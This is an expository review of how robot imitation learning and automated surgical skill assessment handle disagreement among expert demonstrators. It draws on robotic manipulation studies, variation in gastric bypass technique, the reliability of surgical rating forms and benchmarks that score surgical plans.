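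An engineer could instead apply every expert's limit at once. In the driving example this means a gap of at least 2 seconds, which satisfies both drivers but slows traffic. But if one obstetrician considers cutting near the bladder unacceptable and her colleague considers stretching there unacceptable, the robot can use neither method of entry and cannot operate. More recordings of the two surgeons won't resolve this. Someone with authority over the robot has to decide which limit applies, most openly by writing a rule that both surgeons can read and challenge.

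## Robot trials with several human demonstrators

Most trials with human demonstrators train a policy to copy recorded actions and don't learn a reward. They can still show how mixing different techniques in the training data affects a policy's performance. Few of these trials train a physical robot on recordings from several people, and the best-known comparison of data from one operator with data from several used simulation.

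### One operator or six

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a collection of tasks and recordings that many later studies use. People controlled the robot arms remotely. For each of four simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying ability recorded 50 each. The table compares ordinary behaviour cloning with a version that also uses information from recent steps.

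| Task (success rate) | One operator, no memory | Six operators, no memory | One operator, memory | Six operators, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

The six operators supplied 50% more demonstrations, but their data never produced a better policy. Mandlekar and colleagues think the likely cause is a mixture of poor demonstrations and different solutions to the same task. On the nut task, switching to six operators lowered performance by 26 points for the policy without memory, but by only 6 for the policy with memory. The drop may be smaller with memory because the policy can use the arm's last few movements to identify which approach is under way and continue with it.

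The policy with memory also drew its actions from a mixture of bell curves, which can fit a separate curve to each technique. When the researchers made it predict a single action instead, its success rate on the hammer task with six operators fell by 58% in relative terms.

The six operators differed in skill as well as technique. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, so the table cannot show how much of the loss comes from legitimate differences in technique. Poor recordings weren't always harmful. With memory, training on the best pair's 100 recordings of the nut task gave 66.0% success, and adding 100 from the weakest pair raised this to 73.3%. Without memory, the same addition lowered success from 58.7% to 46.7%.

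Robomimic also includes three tasks on a real arm, but one operator recorded all 200 demonstrations for each, so they don't test disagreement between demonstrators.

### A style code that the robot does not use

A policy that predicts the experts' mean action can drive into an obstacle that every expert avoids. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, tried to prevent such averaging with a hidden style variable, $z$. Their method, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), plans movements in chunks, typically of 100.

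During training, a network called the encoder compresses the demonstrator's next movements into $z$. The policy is then trained to reproduce those movements from the camera images, the arm's position and $z$. If $z$ records that the demonstrator went left, the policy's output need not be a compromise between left and right. A penalty with weight $\beta$ limits how much information $z$ can carry.

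When the robot runs, ACT has no future movement to encode, so it sets $z$ to zero, the centre of its assumed range. The same view therefore always produces the same plan. Nobody chooses the style, and zero may not match any style that a person demonstrated.

Zhao and colleagues reported that removing the encoder cut average success on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2% when the demonstrations came from a human. Removing it made almost no difference when they came from a scripted program. This suggested that variety in human demonstrations requires a style variable, but one person recorded all of them, so the variety consisted of things like handing over a piece of tape at a slightly different point each time.

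The result has also failed to replicate. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the experiment with the original code and images. Over ten pairs of training runs, policies with the encoder did 3.3 percentage points better on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.0 to 13.6. None of the settings Kang tried came close to the published 2%, and the cause of the discrepancy is still unknown.

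Kang then checked what $z$ contained. At the standard penalty, replacing it with zero or swapping it between recordings changed the policy's error by less than 1%. In another test, a scripted robot handed over a cube either high or low, depending on a coin flip. At the standard penalty, $z$ barely helped the policy reproduce that choice. Removing the penalty made $z$ informative, but the robot gains little from this because it sets $z$ to zero when it runs.

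Without a useful $z$, ACT's best single prediction for each number in the plan is the median of the demonstrated values, because ACT minimises absolute error. If 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left ($y=-1$) and 40% on the right ($y=+1$), the mean is −0.2 but the median is −1. The car therefore passes on the left and avoids the obstacle, and the minority has no influence.

Kang points out that medians can also produce a plan that nobody demonstrated. Suppose an operation has three optional movements, and each of three surgeons skips a different one. Two of the three surgeons make each movement, so the median plan includes all three movements.

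### Starting from noise

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) can represent several techniques without a style variable. It adds random noise to recorded action sequences and trains a network to predict that noise. To act, the robot starts with a sequence of pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps.

A simplified version of the obstacle example shows why this avoids the middle. Let the recorded positions be −1 and +1, equally often, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate of the original position, given a noisy position $x$, is

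$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=\tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

At $x=0.5$, the estimate is 0.12 when $\sigma=2$ and 0.96 when $\sigma=0.5$. The early, very noisy steps barely favor either side, but the later ones pull strongly towards the nearer side. The starting noise and the small random disturbances added along the way determine which side the process ends on.

Chi and colleagues gave the example of a robot that could go round a T-shaped block on either side before pushing it. The policy used both routes across different runs, and planning several movements together helped it keep to one route within each run.

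If the policy reproduced its data perfectly, it would use each technique as often as the demonstrators did, much like the uniform mixture. A surgical robot with such a policy might cut tissue in one patient and stretch it in the next, even though their anatomy is the same. Its operator could trace the difference to a random number but could not give a medical reason for it.

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies usually concentrate on only some of the demonstrated behaviours, even when the demonstrations are balanced. The paper traces this to the random pairing of actions with noise during training. Matching them deliberately brought back missing behaviours in simulation and on real tasks, although the robot may perform the recovered behaviours badly.

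A policy that starts from noise can still produce actions between two techniques. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) shows that keeping the techniques apart requires the policy's output to change steeply as the starting noise changes. If the output changes continuously, some starting points must lead to in-between actions, though a steeper change makes those starting points rarer.

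A high success rate doesn't show whether a policy has kept the demonstrators' techniques distinct. In tests on common benchmarks, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that the success of diffusion and related policies did not come from representing several behaviours. A simple policy that refined its prediction in two steps did essentially as well as one of the leading types. To find out whether a policy still uses a minority technique, an engineer therefore has to run the robot many times and count how often that technique appears.

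### Asking newcomers to conform

Another approach is to get rid of the disagreement while people are still recording. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, begin with a base policy trained on one proficient operator. When a new demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$, they score its compatibility as

$$M=\begin{cases}1-\min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right) & \text{if the situation is familiar}\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

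Five copies of the base policy each predict an action, and a situation counts as familiar if their predictions are close together. The score is zero when the squared difference reaches or exceeds the threshold $\lambda$. In one task, $\lambda=0.4$, so a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75. The formula does not include whether the new action works.

In one trial, a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base operator recorded 15 demonstrations, always tilting the pan forwards, and the resulting policy succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then added five demonstrations each without guidance, and average success fell to 30%. Some of the new demonstrations tilted the pan sideways, and one retrained policy moved sideways and forwards before failing.

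The same four people then watched the base operator's technique and recorded five more demonstrations each, with red and green signals showing when they departed from it. Success rose to 85%. This is strong evidence that mixing techniques had lowered success, but it comes from only four people, and the guided session always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The policy also predicted a single action for each view, which made it particularly vulnerable to mixed techniques.

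A demonstration that is incompatible with one type of policy may be harmless to another. In a simulated task of putting a hammer in a drawer, adding five demonstrations from one operator reduced the standard policy's success rate from 24.7% to 8.0%, while a policy with memory scored 43.3% without them and 48.0% with them. Another operator's demonstrations lowered both policies' success rates.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the first operator's preferences as correct. If she pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else to do the same. They chose tasks where they thought such preferences didn't matter, and hope future versions will let users override the default.

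In surgery, the preferences matter. An obstetrician with a good reason for blunt entry would see a red signal because the first surgeon used a blade. If she complied, the recordings would show agreement that did not exist. Anyone investigating the robot later would need the rejected recordings, or at least a count of them, to discover that the surgeons had disagreed.

### What filters remove

Engineers can also collect all the demonstrations and discard some later. *TUCO* (2026) reviews these methods and groups studies of consistency and of compatibility between demonstrators with other measures of quality. That is reasonable when inconsistency means error, but competent demonstrators who use a less common technique are also inconsistent with the majority.

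Suppose an engineer has 100 recordings of abdominal entry and scores each from −1 (fully blunt) to +1 (fully sharp). Eighty-five clean sharp entries score +1, five sharp entries score 0.5 because of a slip, and ten clean blunt entries score −1. The average is 0.775.

| Recording | Number | Squared distance from overall average | Squared distance from its own technique's average |
|---|---|---|---|
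| Clean sharp entry | 85 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Sharp entry with a slip | 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Clean blunt entry | 10 | 3.15 | 0 |

A filter that discards the ten recordings furthest from the overall average removes every blunt entry and keeps every slip. If the engineer sorts the recordings by technique first, the five slips stand out, but this requires technique labels or groups the program can identify reliably.

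Current filters measure demonstration quality in different ways, and some are more likely than others to discard minority techniques. *Learning from the Best* (2026) favours smooth movements. On a real pushing task, one of its filters improved success by 20% with half the data. On robomimic's hammer task, another improved it by 16% using 50 of 300 demonstrations. Each robomimic operator recorded 50 demonstrations, so a filter this strict could keep only one person's work. A smoothness measure may identify hesitation, but it could also penalise techniques that involve deliberate stops.

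Engineers can keep deliberate pauses if they record the reasons for them. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that uses the video and task information to remove motionless frames, except those where the robot is waiting for a container to fill or a conveyor to deliver something. The equivalent in surgery would be to record the scar tissue along with the cut.

Other filters score recordings by their effect on the trained policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each recorded action influences performance on a separate validation set. It uses the action's strongest effect on any single validation example, because averaging would dilute the influence of actions that matter only in particular situations. This might protect a rare technique, but only if the validation set contains it. The method removed low-quality demonstrations, such as failures, and improved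 policies on real robots.

Filters sometimes discard demonstrations that show what looks like a technique. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests filters on a real arm with three tasks. In one task, the paper rates a filter higher for removing the lower-quality demonstrations. In another, tucking a box away, it rates a filter higher for removing demonstrations that slide the box. Sliding is one way to move a box, so removing those demonstrations is justified only if sliding works less well under the conditions where the robot will operate.

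Filtering each person's demonstrations separately avoids much of the conflict between techniques. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary users, including an older adult, taught a robot arm to open a microwave. The researchers adapted a general-purpose policy separately for each user, once with all of that user's demonstrations and once with the best 60%. Because each policy was adapted to only one user, a strict filter might remove some of the variety in that user's demonstrations, but it couldn't replace her technique with someone else's.

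Success can rise after filtering whether the filter removed errors or a workable technique. To tell which it removed, researchers can train one policy on the discarded recordings alone and another on an equal number of the kept ones. If the two do equally well, the filter probably removed a workable technique. Robomimic includes a similar comparison. On the nut task, a policy with memory succeeded 39.3% of the time when trained on 100 recordings from the weakest pair of demonstrators, compared with 66.0% for the best pair. That suggests a difference in skill, though some good techniques may be harder to copy.

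### When disagreement becomes a measure of expertise

*Imitating the Imperfect* learns a reward, whereas the other methods only copy actions. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes one optimal policy with one inferior policy, where $\alpha_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s share of optimal actions. It trains a model to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to estimate both the $\alpha_i$ and the probability $f(s,a)$ that an action is optimal. The reward is $-\log(1-f(s,a))$.

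On four simulated machines, the method earned at least twice as much reward as the competing methods when the demonstrators' shares of optimal actions ranged from 10% to 90%. But the six demonstrators were programs that mixed actions from a fully trained policy and a half-trained one, so they matched the method's assumption about demonstrators exactly.

The program has only two categories and assumes that one is good and the other is worse. If two groups of equally good surgeons used different techniques, it could treat one technique as optimal and the other as inferior. The data alone don't determine which category is the good one, so the method asks an expert to check five actions. The paper finds that a single check works about as well, but here that would mean one surgeon's answer could decide which technique the robot is rewarded for.

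The program also restarts if its estimates of the demonstrators' expertise are too similar, because similar estimates were a sign of failure in the simulations. But they would be correct for a panel of equally skilled surgeons.

### Surgical robots

Surgical trials have mostly avoided disagreement over technique by limiting who demonstrates. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to follow a suture, which means catching the loose thread after each stitch and holding it taut for the surgeon. One person recorded all 160 demonstrations to keep the style of movement consistent, while the team varied the direction of the thread and the position of the artificial tissue.

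Four types of policy each made 20 test attempts to catch the thread. Success rates ranged from 50% for ACT to 75% for a large model pretrained on data from many robots. In a live trial with a surgeon, the large model completed 92% of stitches. Most failures came from misjudging depth, which is unrelated to disagreement over technique. The trial did not test whether other surgeons would want the thread held the same way.

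Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, removed the appendix from live rabbits with a robot. They attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and trained a diffusion policy on the recordings. They chose the policy's design using 533 demonstrations that two surgeons recorded on dead rabbits. They then trained the final policy only on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, which the paper attributes to "the surgeon", in the singular.

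The policy completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. In the fourth, a safety control stopped an arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. A surgeon supervised throughout and signaled when the policy should move to the next phase.

The surgeons used their instruments as usual, and Yee and colleagues did not standardise technique to a preferred style. However, the policy assumes a fixed order of phases: approach and grasp, lift, approach for the cut, and cut. The team discarded 154 of 1,003 live recordings, nearly all because the sensor data was faulty or the recording wasn't part of the procedure. They discarded nineteen because a phase was missing or the recording ended early. The same check would exclude a recording in which the surgeon deliberately skipped a phase.

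Their simulations also suggest that agreement with the surgeon can be a misleading measure of a policy. As the team retrained more of the vision network, the error in predicting recorded actions fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument deviated too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. In the live operations, the largest such deviation was 0.84 mm, well below the 5 mm at which the system would stop.

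Larger datasets will bring in more surgeons. SRT-H (2025), an earlier system for the da Vinci surgical robot, learned steps of an operation by imitation and used language to guide them. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations on artificial tissue with public surgical videos, including 700 clips of gallbladder surgery. It estimates the instruments' movements from the images, which helped policies work on real tissue. The policy receives camera images and the task name but not the surgeon's identity, so it pools whatever techniques the videos contain. The estimated positions are off by an average of 6.3 mm for one instrument and 9.5 mm for another, which may hide small differences in technique.

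Yee and colleagues have released their recordings. If the files identify which of the two surgeons made each recording, other researchers could train a separate policy on each surgeon's recordings and compare both policies with one trained on all the recordings.

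## How far expert surgeons differ, and how automated assessment treats the differences

Surgical robots have learned mostly from one or two surgeons, so their training data doesn't capture the disagreement among surgeons. Ordinary practice varies much more. In Roux-en-Y gastric bypass, a common weight-loss operation, the surgeon staples off a small pouch at the top of the stomach, joins the small bowel to it, and makes a second join lower down the bowel. Surgeons share that plan but differ on many details.

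### Gastric bypass in 47 countries and two hospitals

In 2025 Hany and colleagues surveyed members of the international federation for obesity surgery. Of the 513 surgeons their invitations reached, 245 (47.8%) sent usable answers.

| Choice | What the surgeons reported |
|---|---|
| Length of the stomach pouch | 53.5% routinely measure it |
| Width of the tube used to size the pouch | From 9 to 15 mm; the most common size, 12 mm, had 41.2% |
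| Total length of the bowel | 21.6% routinely measure it |
| Ring around the pouch | 20.4% use one |
| Join between pouch and bowel | 81.2% use a linear stapler; others use a circular one or sew by hand |
| Gaps left by moving the bowel | 69% routinely close both |

Surgeons who did at least 100 weight-loss operations a year used much the same techniques as those who did fewer, so inexperience is unlikely to explain most of the variation. But a survey records only what surgeons say they do, and those who never measure the pouch cannot report its length accurately.

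Lavanchy, Alapatt and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of surgical technique on intraoperative adverse events*, compared recordings of 70 gastric bypasses from Strasbourg with 70 from Bern (the MultiBypass140 dataset). The two hospitals differed most on three optional steps. The first is dividing the omentum, an apron of fat over the bowel, so that the bowel reaches the stomach pouch with less tension. The other two are closing the Petersen space and the mesenteric defect, gaps through which the bowel can later slip and become trapped (an internal hernia).

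A surgeon watched every video and marked each adverse event, from a trivial bleed to a hole in the bowel. The last two columns below show the number of events divided by the approximate number of operations that included the step.

| Step | Operations with the step, Strasbourg / Bern | Adverse events during it | Events per operation with the step, Strasbourg | Same, Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the omentum | 94% / 36% | 23 / 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
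| Closing the Petersen space | 99% / 16% | 13 / 1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Closing the mesenteric defect | 100% / 21% | 34 / 2 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Much of the difference in events arises because Strasbourg's surgeons performed these steps more often. They also had more events per step, but the Bern rates are based on only five, one and two events.

Over whole operations, Strasbourg had more adverse events (432 against 365), but Bern had more of the serious ones. Bern had 83 bleeds of grade 3 or above on a five-grade scale, and Strasbourg had 53. Which hospital looks safer therefore depends on how much more a large bleed counts than a small one, and a reward function has to include a weight of this kind.

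It is also unclear how much these events matter to patients later. In Bern, the 11 patients who had complications after surgery averaged 5.5 events during the operation, compared with 5.1 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Strasbourg videos are anonymous, so nobody can make the same comparison there.

### What each choice costs the patient

Lavanchy and colleagues cite a Swedish registry study of more than 40,500 patients, in which routinely dividing the omentum reduced later blockages of the small bowel but increased bleeding and bowel injury during the operation. Surgeons can therefore use the same data to defend either dividing the omentum or leaving it alone.

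Closing the gaps also has a drawback. The main evidence on closure comes from a Swedish trial of 2,507 patients at 12 centres, which randomly assigned patients during surgery to have the gaps closed or left open (Stenberg, Szabo and colleagues, 2017, *Health-Related Quality-of-Life after Laparoscopic Gastric Bypass Surgery*). *Long-term safety and efficacy of closure of mesenteric defects* (BJS Academy, 2023) reports that, over ten years, 14.9% of patients with open gaps needed another operation for a blocked bowel, compared with 7.8% of those with closed gaps.

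That count starts on day 31, but most of the harm from closure comes earlier. Stitching the gaps can kink the lower join and block the bowel within days. *Impact of mesenteric defect closure technique on complications after gastric bypass* reports that these early blockages became less common in Sweden as surgeons gained experience and adapted the technique, though most of the adaptations were never tested in a trial.

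Another trial, the Danish *Randomized clinical trial on closure versus non-closure of mesenteric defects* (2021), used clips instead of stitches. According to Bariatric News' *Mesenteric defect closure in LRYGB*, closure again reduced internal hernias and again caused more complications after surgery, mostly from twisting at the lower join. However, *Closure of Mesenteric Defects during Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass* reports that closure did not reduce internal hernias. When patients in that study needed another operation after closure, it typically took place within two weeks for a kinked join and after more than a year for a suspected hernia.

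Both disagreements count as legitimate, because each technique trades one complication for another. But the disagreement about the gaps is closer to being settled. BJS Academy's commentator called the Swedish trial "well powered and definitive". A surgeon who leaves the gaps open now has to argue that avoiding early kinks outweighs about seven extra reoperations per 100 patients over ten years. That could be true for a surgeon who has rarely stitched the gaps, but is harder to defend for one who has done it hundreds of times.

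A surgical video ends with the operation, so a program that learns from video misses any harm that appears later. The video can show the 34 adverse events that happened while Strasbourg's surgeons closed the mesenteric defect, but not the blocked bowels that closure prevented years later. A program that scores operations by their visible adverse events would therefore favour leaving the defect open, against the best long-term evidence.

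### Rating skill separately from technique

In 2013, Birkmeyer and colleagues studied twenty American surgeons and found that those with higher peer ratings had lower complication rates. The study used 33 reviewers, according to *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023), which found 41 rating tools for keyhole surgery. Twelve studies compared a tool's scores with patients' results, and in eleven of them better scores went with better results. In one, covering 37,074 patients, surgeons in the top quarter for rated skill had leaks in 0.27% of patients, compared with 0.65% for those in the bottom quarter.

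Most general rating forms rate how well the surgeon works, regardless of the technique she chooses. In *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment*, Kramp, van Det and colleagues (2015) used two common ones, which cover areas such as depth perception, use of both hands, respect for tissue and the flow of the operation. A surgeon could leave both gaps open and still get full marks. Forms written for a particular operation are more likely to penalize a choice of technique, because they score the operation's key steps separately. If closing the gaps is one of those steps, a surgeon who chooses to leave them open loses points for skill.

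Researchers usually check a form by having several people rate the same recordings and calculating a reliability coefficient. In its basic form this is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{performance}}}{V_{\text{performance}}+V_{\text{rater}}},$$

where $V_{\text{performance}}$ is the variance in scores due to real differences between the recordings and $V_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance due to differences between raters. Perfect agreement gives 1.

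| Study | Raters | Recordings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramp and colleagues | 7 surgeons and 3 senior trainees | 3 gallbladder removals by trainees | 0.74, 0.78 and 0.84 on three forms |
| Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues | 4 surgeons | 949 clips being applied in gallbladder removals | 0.79 |
| Olsen and colleagues | 2 experienced surgeons | 45 simulated robotic prostate operations | 0.61 |
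| Olsen and colleagues | 149 laypeople | The same 45 | 0.29 |

The two other studies in the table are Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues (2021), *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, and Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*. The studies calculate their figures differently, so small gaps between the figures mean little.

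The choice of recordings also affects measured reliability. Kramp and colleagues' three trainees had done 3, 9 and 27 gallbladder removals, so telling them apart was fairly easy. If the performance variance on such a set were 1 and the rater variance 0.25, the reliability would be 0.8. If the same raters judged only experts, whose performance variance was 0.25, the reliability would fall to 0.5 even though the raters were just as careful.

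Low agreement does not necessarily come from a dispute about technique either. In Olsen and colleagues' study, the two experts trained together until they agreed on a standard, yet one still tended to score several points lower than the other on a scale from 5 to 25.

Surgeons' ratings can agree closely even when the surgeons disagree about technique. Suppose two surgeons rate four operations from 1 to 5. One always closes the gaps and takes a point off for leaving them open, while the other never closes them and takes a point off for closing them.

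| Operation | Rater who closes the gaps | Rater who leaves them open |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, gaps closed | 5 | 4 |
| Clumsy, gaps closed | 2 | 1 |
| Skilled, gaps open | 4 | 5 |
| Clumsy, gaps open | 1 | 2 |

Their scores correlate at 0.8, in the same range as the higher correlations found among real surgeons, even though they disagree about technique in every case. The correlation is high because differences in skill affect the scores much more than the disagreement does. Averaging their scores cancels the two biases, but only because the panel is balanced. A panel of only surgeons who close the gaps would agree perfectly and would take a point off every operation that left the gaps open.

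### From ratings to a skill model

A program trained on the average of such ratings gets no information about how far the surgeons disagreed. Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues built one to rate how surgeons clip the duct and artery of the gallbladder. A neural network found the clip applier in each video frame, a second stage turned its path into ten measures of movement, and a linear formula predicted the surgeons' average rating from those measures. If two surgeons rated a video 3 and 5, the program was trained on a 4, just as it would have been if both had rated it 4.

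The program separated good clips (rated 3 or more) from poor ones with 87% accuracy. But even calling every clip good would be right about 75% of the time if the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, since they averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of about 1.

The number of frames in which the clip applier appeared and the distance it travelled had the strongest negative correlations with ratings, at −0.40 and −0.35. Both may well reflect hesitation, but a surgeon who deliberately takes longer, perhaps to check behind the duct before clipping, would also lose points.

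Hutchinson, Chen and Alemzadeh (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Motion-level Skill Assessment in Robotic Surgery*, looked for signs of poor skill that depend less on style. They counted movements that undo each other, such as touching the needle to the fabric, withdrawing it and touching again. In a suturing exercise, these appeared in 13.2% of novices' gestures and 7.6% of experts'. They did not treat such a movement as wasted if two expert surgeons had included it in the ideal sequence for that gesture, since regrasping a needle is sometimes the right way to turn it. This is fairer than penalising every departure from a reference, though the two experts' technique still determines which movements count as necessary.

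### Surgeons absent from the training data

A skill model may do well by recognising individual surgeons. Hutchinson and colleagues used JIGSAWS, a public collection of robotic training exercises, whose 103 recordings come from eight surgeons: two experts, two intermediates and four novices. A program that learned only to recognise each surgeon's movements could correctly grade any further recording of those eight, but would have no basis for grading a ninth.

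Whether a test can detect this depends on how researchers divide the data. Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues divided their clips at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The 949 clips came from 242 operations, about four per operation, so clips from the same surgeon on the same day could appear in both sets.

Holding out every recording by one surgeon is a stricter test. But JIGSAWS has only two experts, so holding one out leaves the other as the only example of expertise. If the classifier then gives the held-out expert a low grade, the reason may be that she works differently from her colleague. To find out whether a classifier marks down unfamiliar techniques, researchers would need several experts from each school of technique and would have to hold out a whole school at a time.

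### Moving a model to the other hospital

MultiBypass140 allows something close to that test, because the training videos from one city include none of the other city's surgeons. In *Challenges in Multi-centric Generalization*, Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise 12 phases and 46 finer steps in the videos. The table gives results for their main model, which uses the order of events as well as the images. Accuracy is the share of frames labelled correctly. The F1 score combines the share of labels that are right with the share of true cases that are detected, and gives short phases the same weight as long ones.

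| Training videos | Test videos | Phase accuracy | Phase F1 | Step accuracy | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Bern | 85.3% | 62.4% | 67.5% | 48.0% |
| Strasbourg | Bern | 72.4% | 39.1% | 49.0% | 23.2% |
| Both | Bern | 85.6% | 60.6% | 67.7% | 46.8% |
| Strasbourg | Strasbourg | 90.2% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| Bern | Strasbourg | 64.4% | 33.1% | 44.9% | 23.8% |
| Both | Strasbourg | 90.2% | 81.9% | 78.0% | 58.4% |

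Changing hospital cut the F1 scores by more than a third in every case, and by more than half in three of the four. Not all of this drop comes from technique, because the hospitals also differ in instruments, lighting and patients, as Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy of their simpler network, which processes one frame at a time and has no information about the order of events, also fell from 82.5% to 57.3% on the Strasbourg videos. So a good part of the loss must come from what individual frames look like, or from steps that were rare in the training videos.

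Other systems also perform worse at new centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a program that finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the gallbladder's duct. Its average error grew from 63 seconds in the original tests to 124 seconds across four other centres. The clips it extracted were good enough to judge the surgeon's safety check in 91% of the original cases and 75% of the later ones.

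Training on videos from both hospitals restored the model's performance almost completely, but it did not clearly outperform the single-hospital models, even with twice as many videos. Pooling seems to have worked here, but recognition is an easier problem than choosing what to do. Each frame has one correct label, so both hospitals' techniques can appear in the training data without conflict. The two surgeons who labelled the videos also agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.96 for phases and 0.81 for steps).

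A program that plans the operation has to choose whether to close the mesenteric defect, which surgeons did in about 60% of the pooled videos. A planner that always follows the majority would close it in every patient, including those in Bern, where surgeons usually leave it open. One that samples from the pooled data would close it in about 60% of patients in both cities, which matches neither hospital's rate. Conditioning on the hospital would reproduce both rates, but wouldn't determine which practice a third hospital should follow.

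### Scoring plans against one recording

Developers usually score a surgical planner by comparing its plan with what one surgeon did. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, tested whether such scores separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. They assembled 191 valid and 199 invalid step sequences for phases of gastric bypass and scored each against the standard sequence for its phase, counting a score of at least 0.7 as acceptance.

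Testing the new join for leaks shows how such scores go wrong. The standard sequence is to place a tube, clamp the bowel below the join, inject dye and look for leaks. The clamp must come before the dye, or the dye escapes down the bowel and the test is invalid.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose a surgeon also positions a retractor at the start and uses suction after clamping, both of which are allowed. Her plan has six steps and differs from the standard by two insertions, so a simple version of the score is $1-2/6\approx0.67$, and the valid plan fails. Relative order accuracy checks whether each pair of steps is in the right order. A plan that injects the dye before clamping still has five of the six pairs in the right order, so it scores 0.83 and passes, even though the mistake makes the dye test useless.

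Li and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole set. The last column is the average of the two percentages, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 18.8% | 89.9% | 54% |
| Jaccard index (shared content) | 40.3% | 71.4% | 56% |
| Relative order accuracy | 93.2% | 17.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 99.5% | 63.8% | 82% |
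| GPT 5.2 as judge | 97.4% | 69.8% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge | 61.8% | 92.0% | 77% |

Edit distance rejected more than four in five valid plans, and relative order accuracy detected only about one in six invalid ones. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A planner trained to maximise edit similarity would learn to copy one surgeon's sequence and be penalised for using a colleague's equally safe one.

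The language models did better, although Gemini 3 Pro caught only 11.3% of the plans whose sole fault was the order of steps, and GPT 5.2 only 18.3%. This may be partly because their instructions were to reject a plan for its order only if that order made the goal impossible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 80.3% of these plans but also rejected 38% of the valid ones. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

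### Rules that leave out disputed preferences

Li and colleagues propose scoring plans against written rules instead. Two experienced bypass surgeons turned the protocol behind MultiBypass140 into rules for each phase. The rules list the phase's required and optional steps, which steps must come before others, and when a step may no longer appear. A plan is valid if it breaks none of these rules.

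The surgeons' rules included only what followed directly from the protocol, and left out preferences that were disputed or particular to one hospital. For instance, dividing the omentum before making the stomach pouch breaks no rule. Because the rules apply within a phase, they don't specify whether a surgeon should divide the omentum or close the gaps at all. The rules are short enough for another surgeon to read and dispute, unlike limits that a program infers from demonstrations.

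Rules also keep a program from treating a recording as correct just because an expert made it. In gallbladder surgery, the "critical view of safety" requires the surgeon to clear the area around the duct and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder before cutting either. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Fernicola, Palomba and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,108 patients in which surgeons' notes recorded this view in 80% of cases, but reviewers who watched the videos found it in 10.8%. A program that learned the limits from those videos would treat the check as optional. But Cosma and colleagues note that severe inflammation can make the full view unsafe or impossible to achieve, so a rule that always required it could do harm.

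The rules in the bypass benchmark, which are based on two hospitals, may exclude a technique by accident. The benchmark's list of 46 steps includes stapling the join between pouch and bowel, but has no step for sewing the whole join by hand, which some of the surgeons in the worldwide survey do. If the rules for that phase require stapling, a hand-sewn join counts as a violation.

The benchmark can't test whether its rules are right, because it uses them to decide which plans are valid. The rules also set only a minimum standard, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a pass or fail score ignores efficiency and any preference among valid plans. This is mostly an advantage when experts disagree on technique, because the score covers only what they agree on. However, a robot still has to choose one of the valid plans, and the rules provide no basis for that choice.

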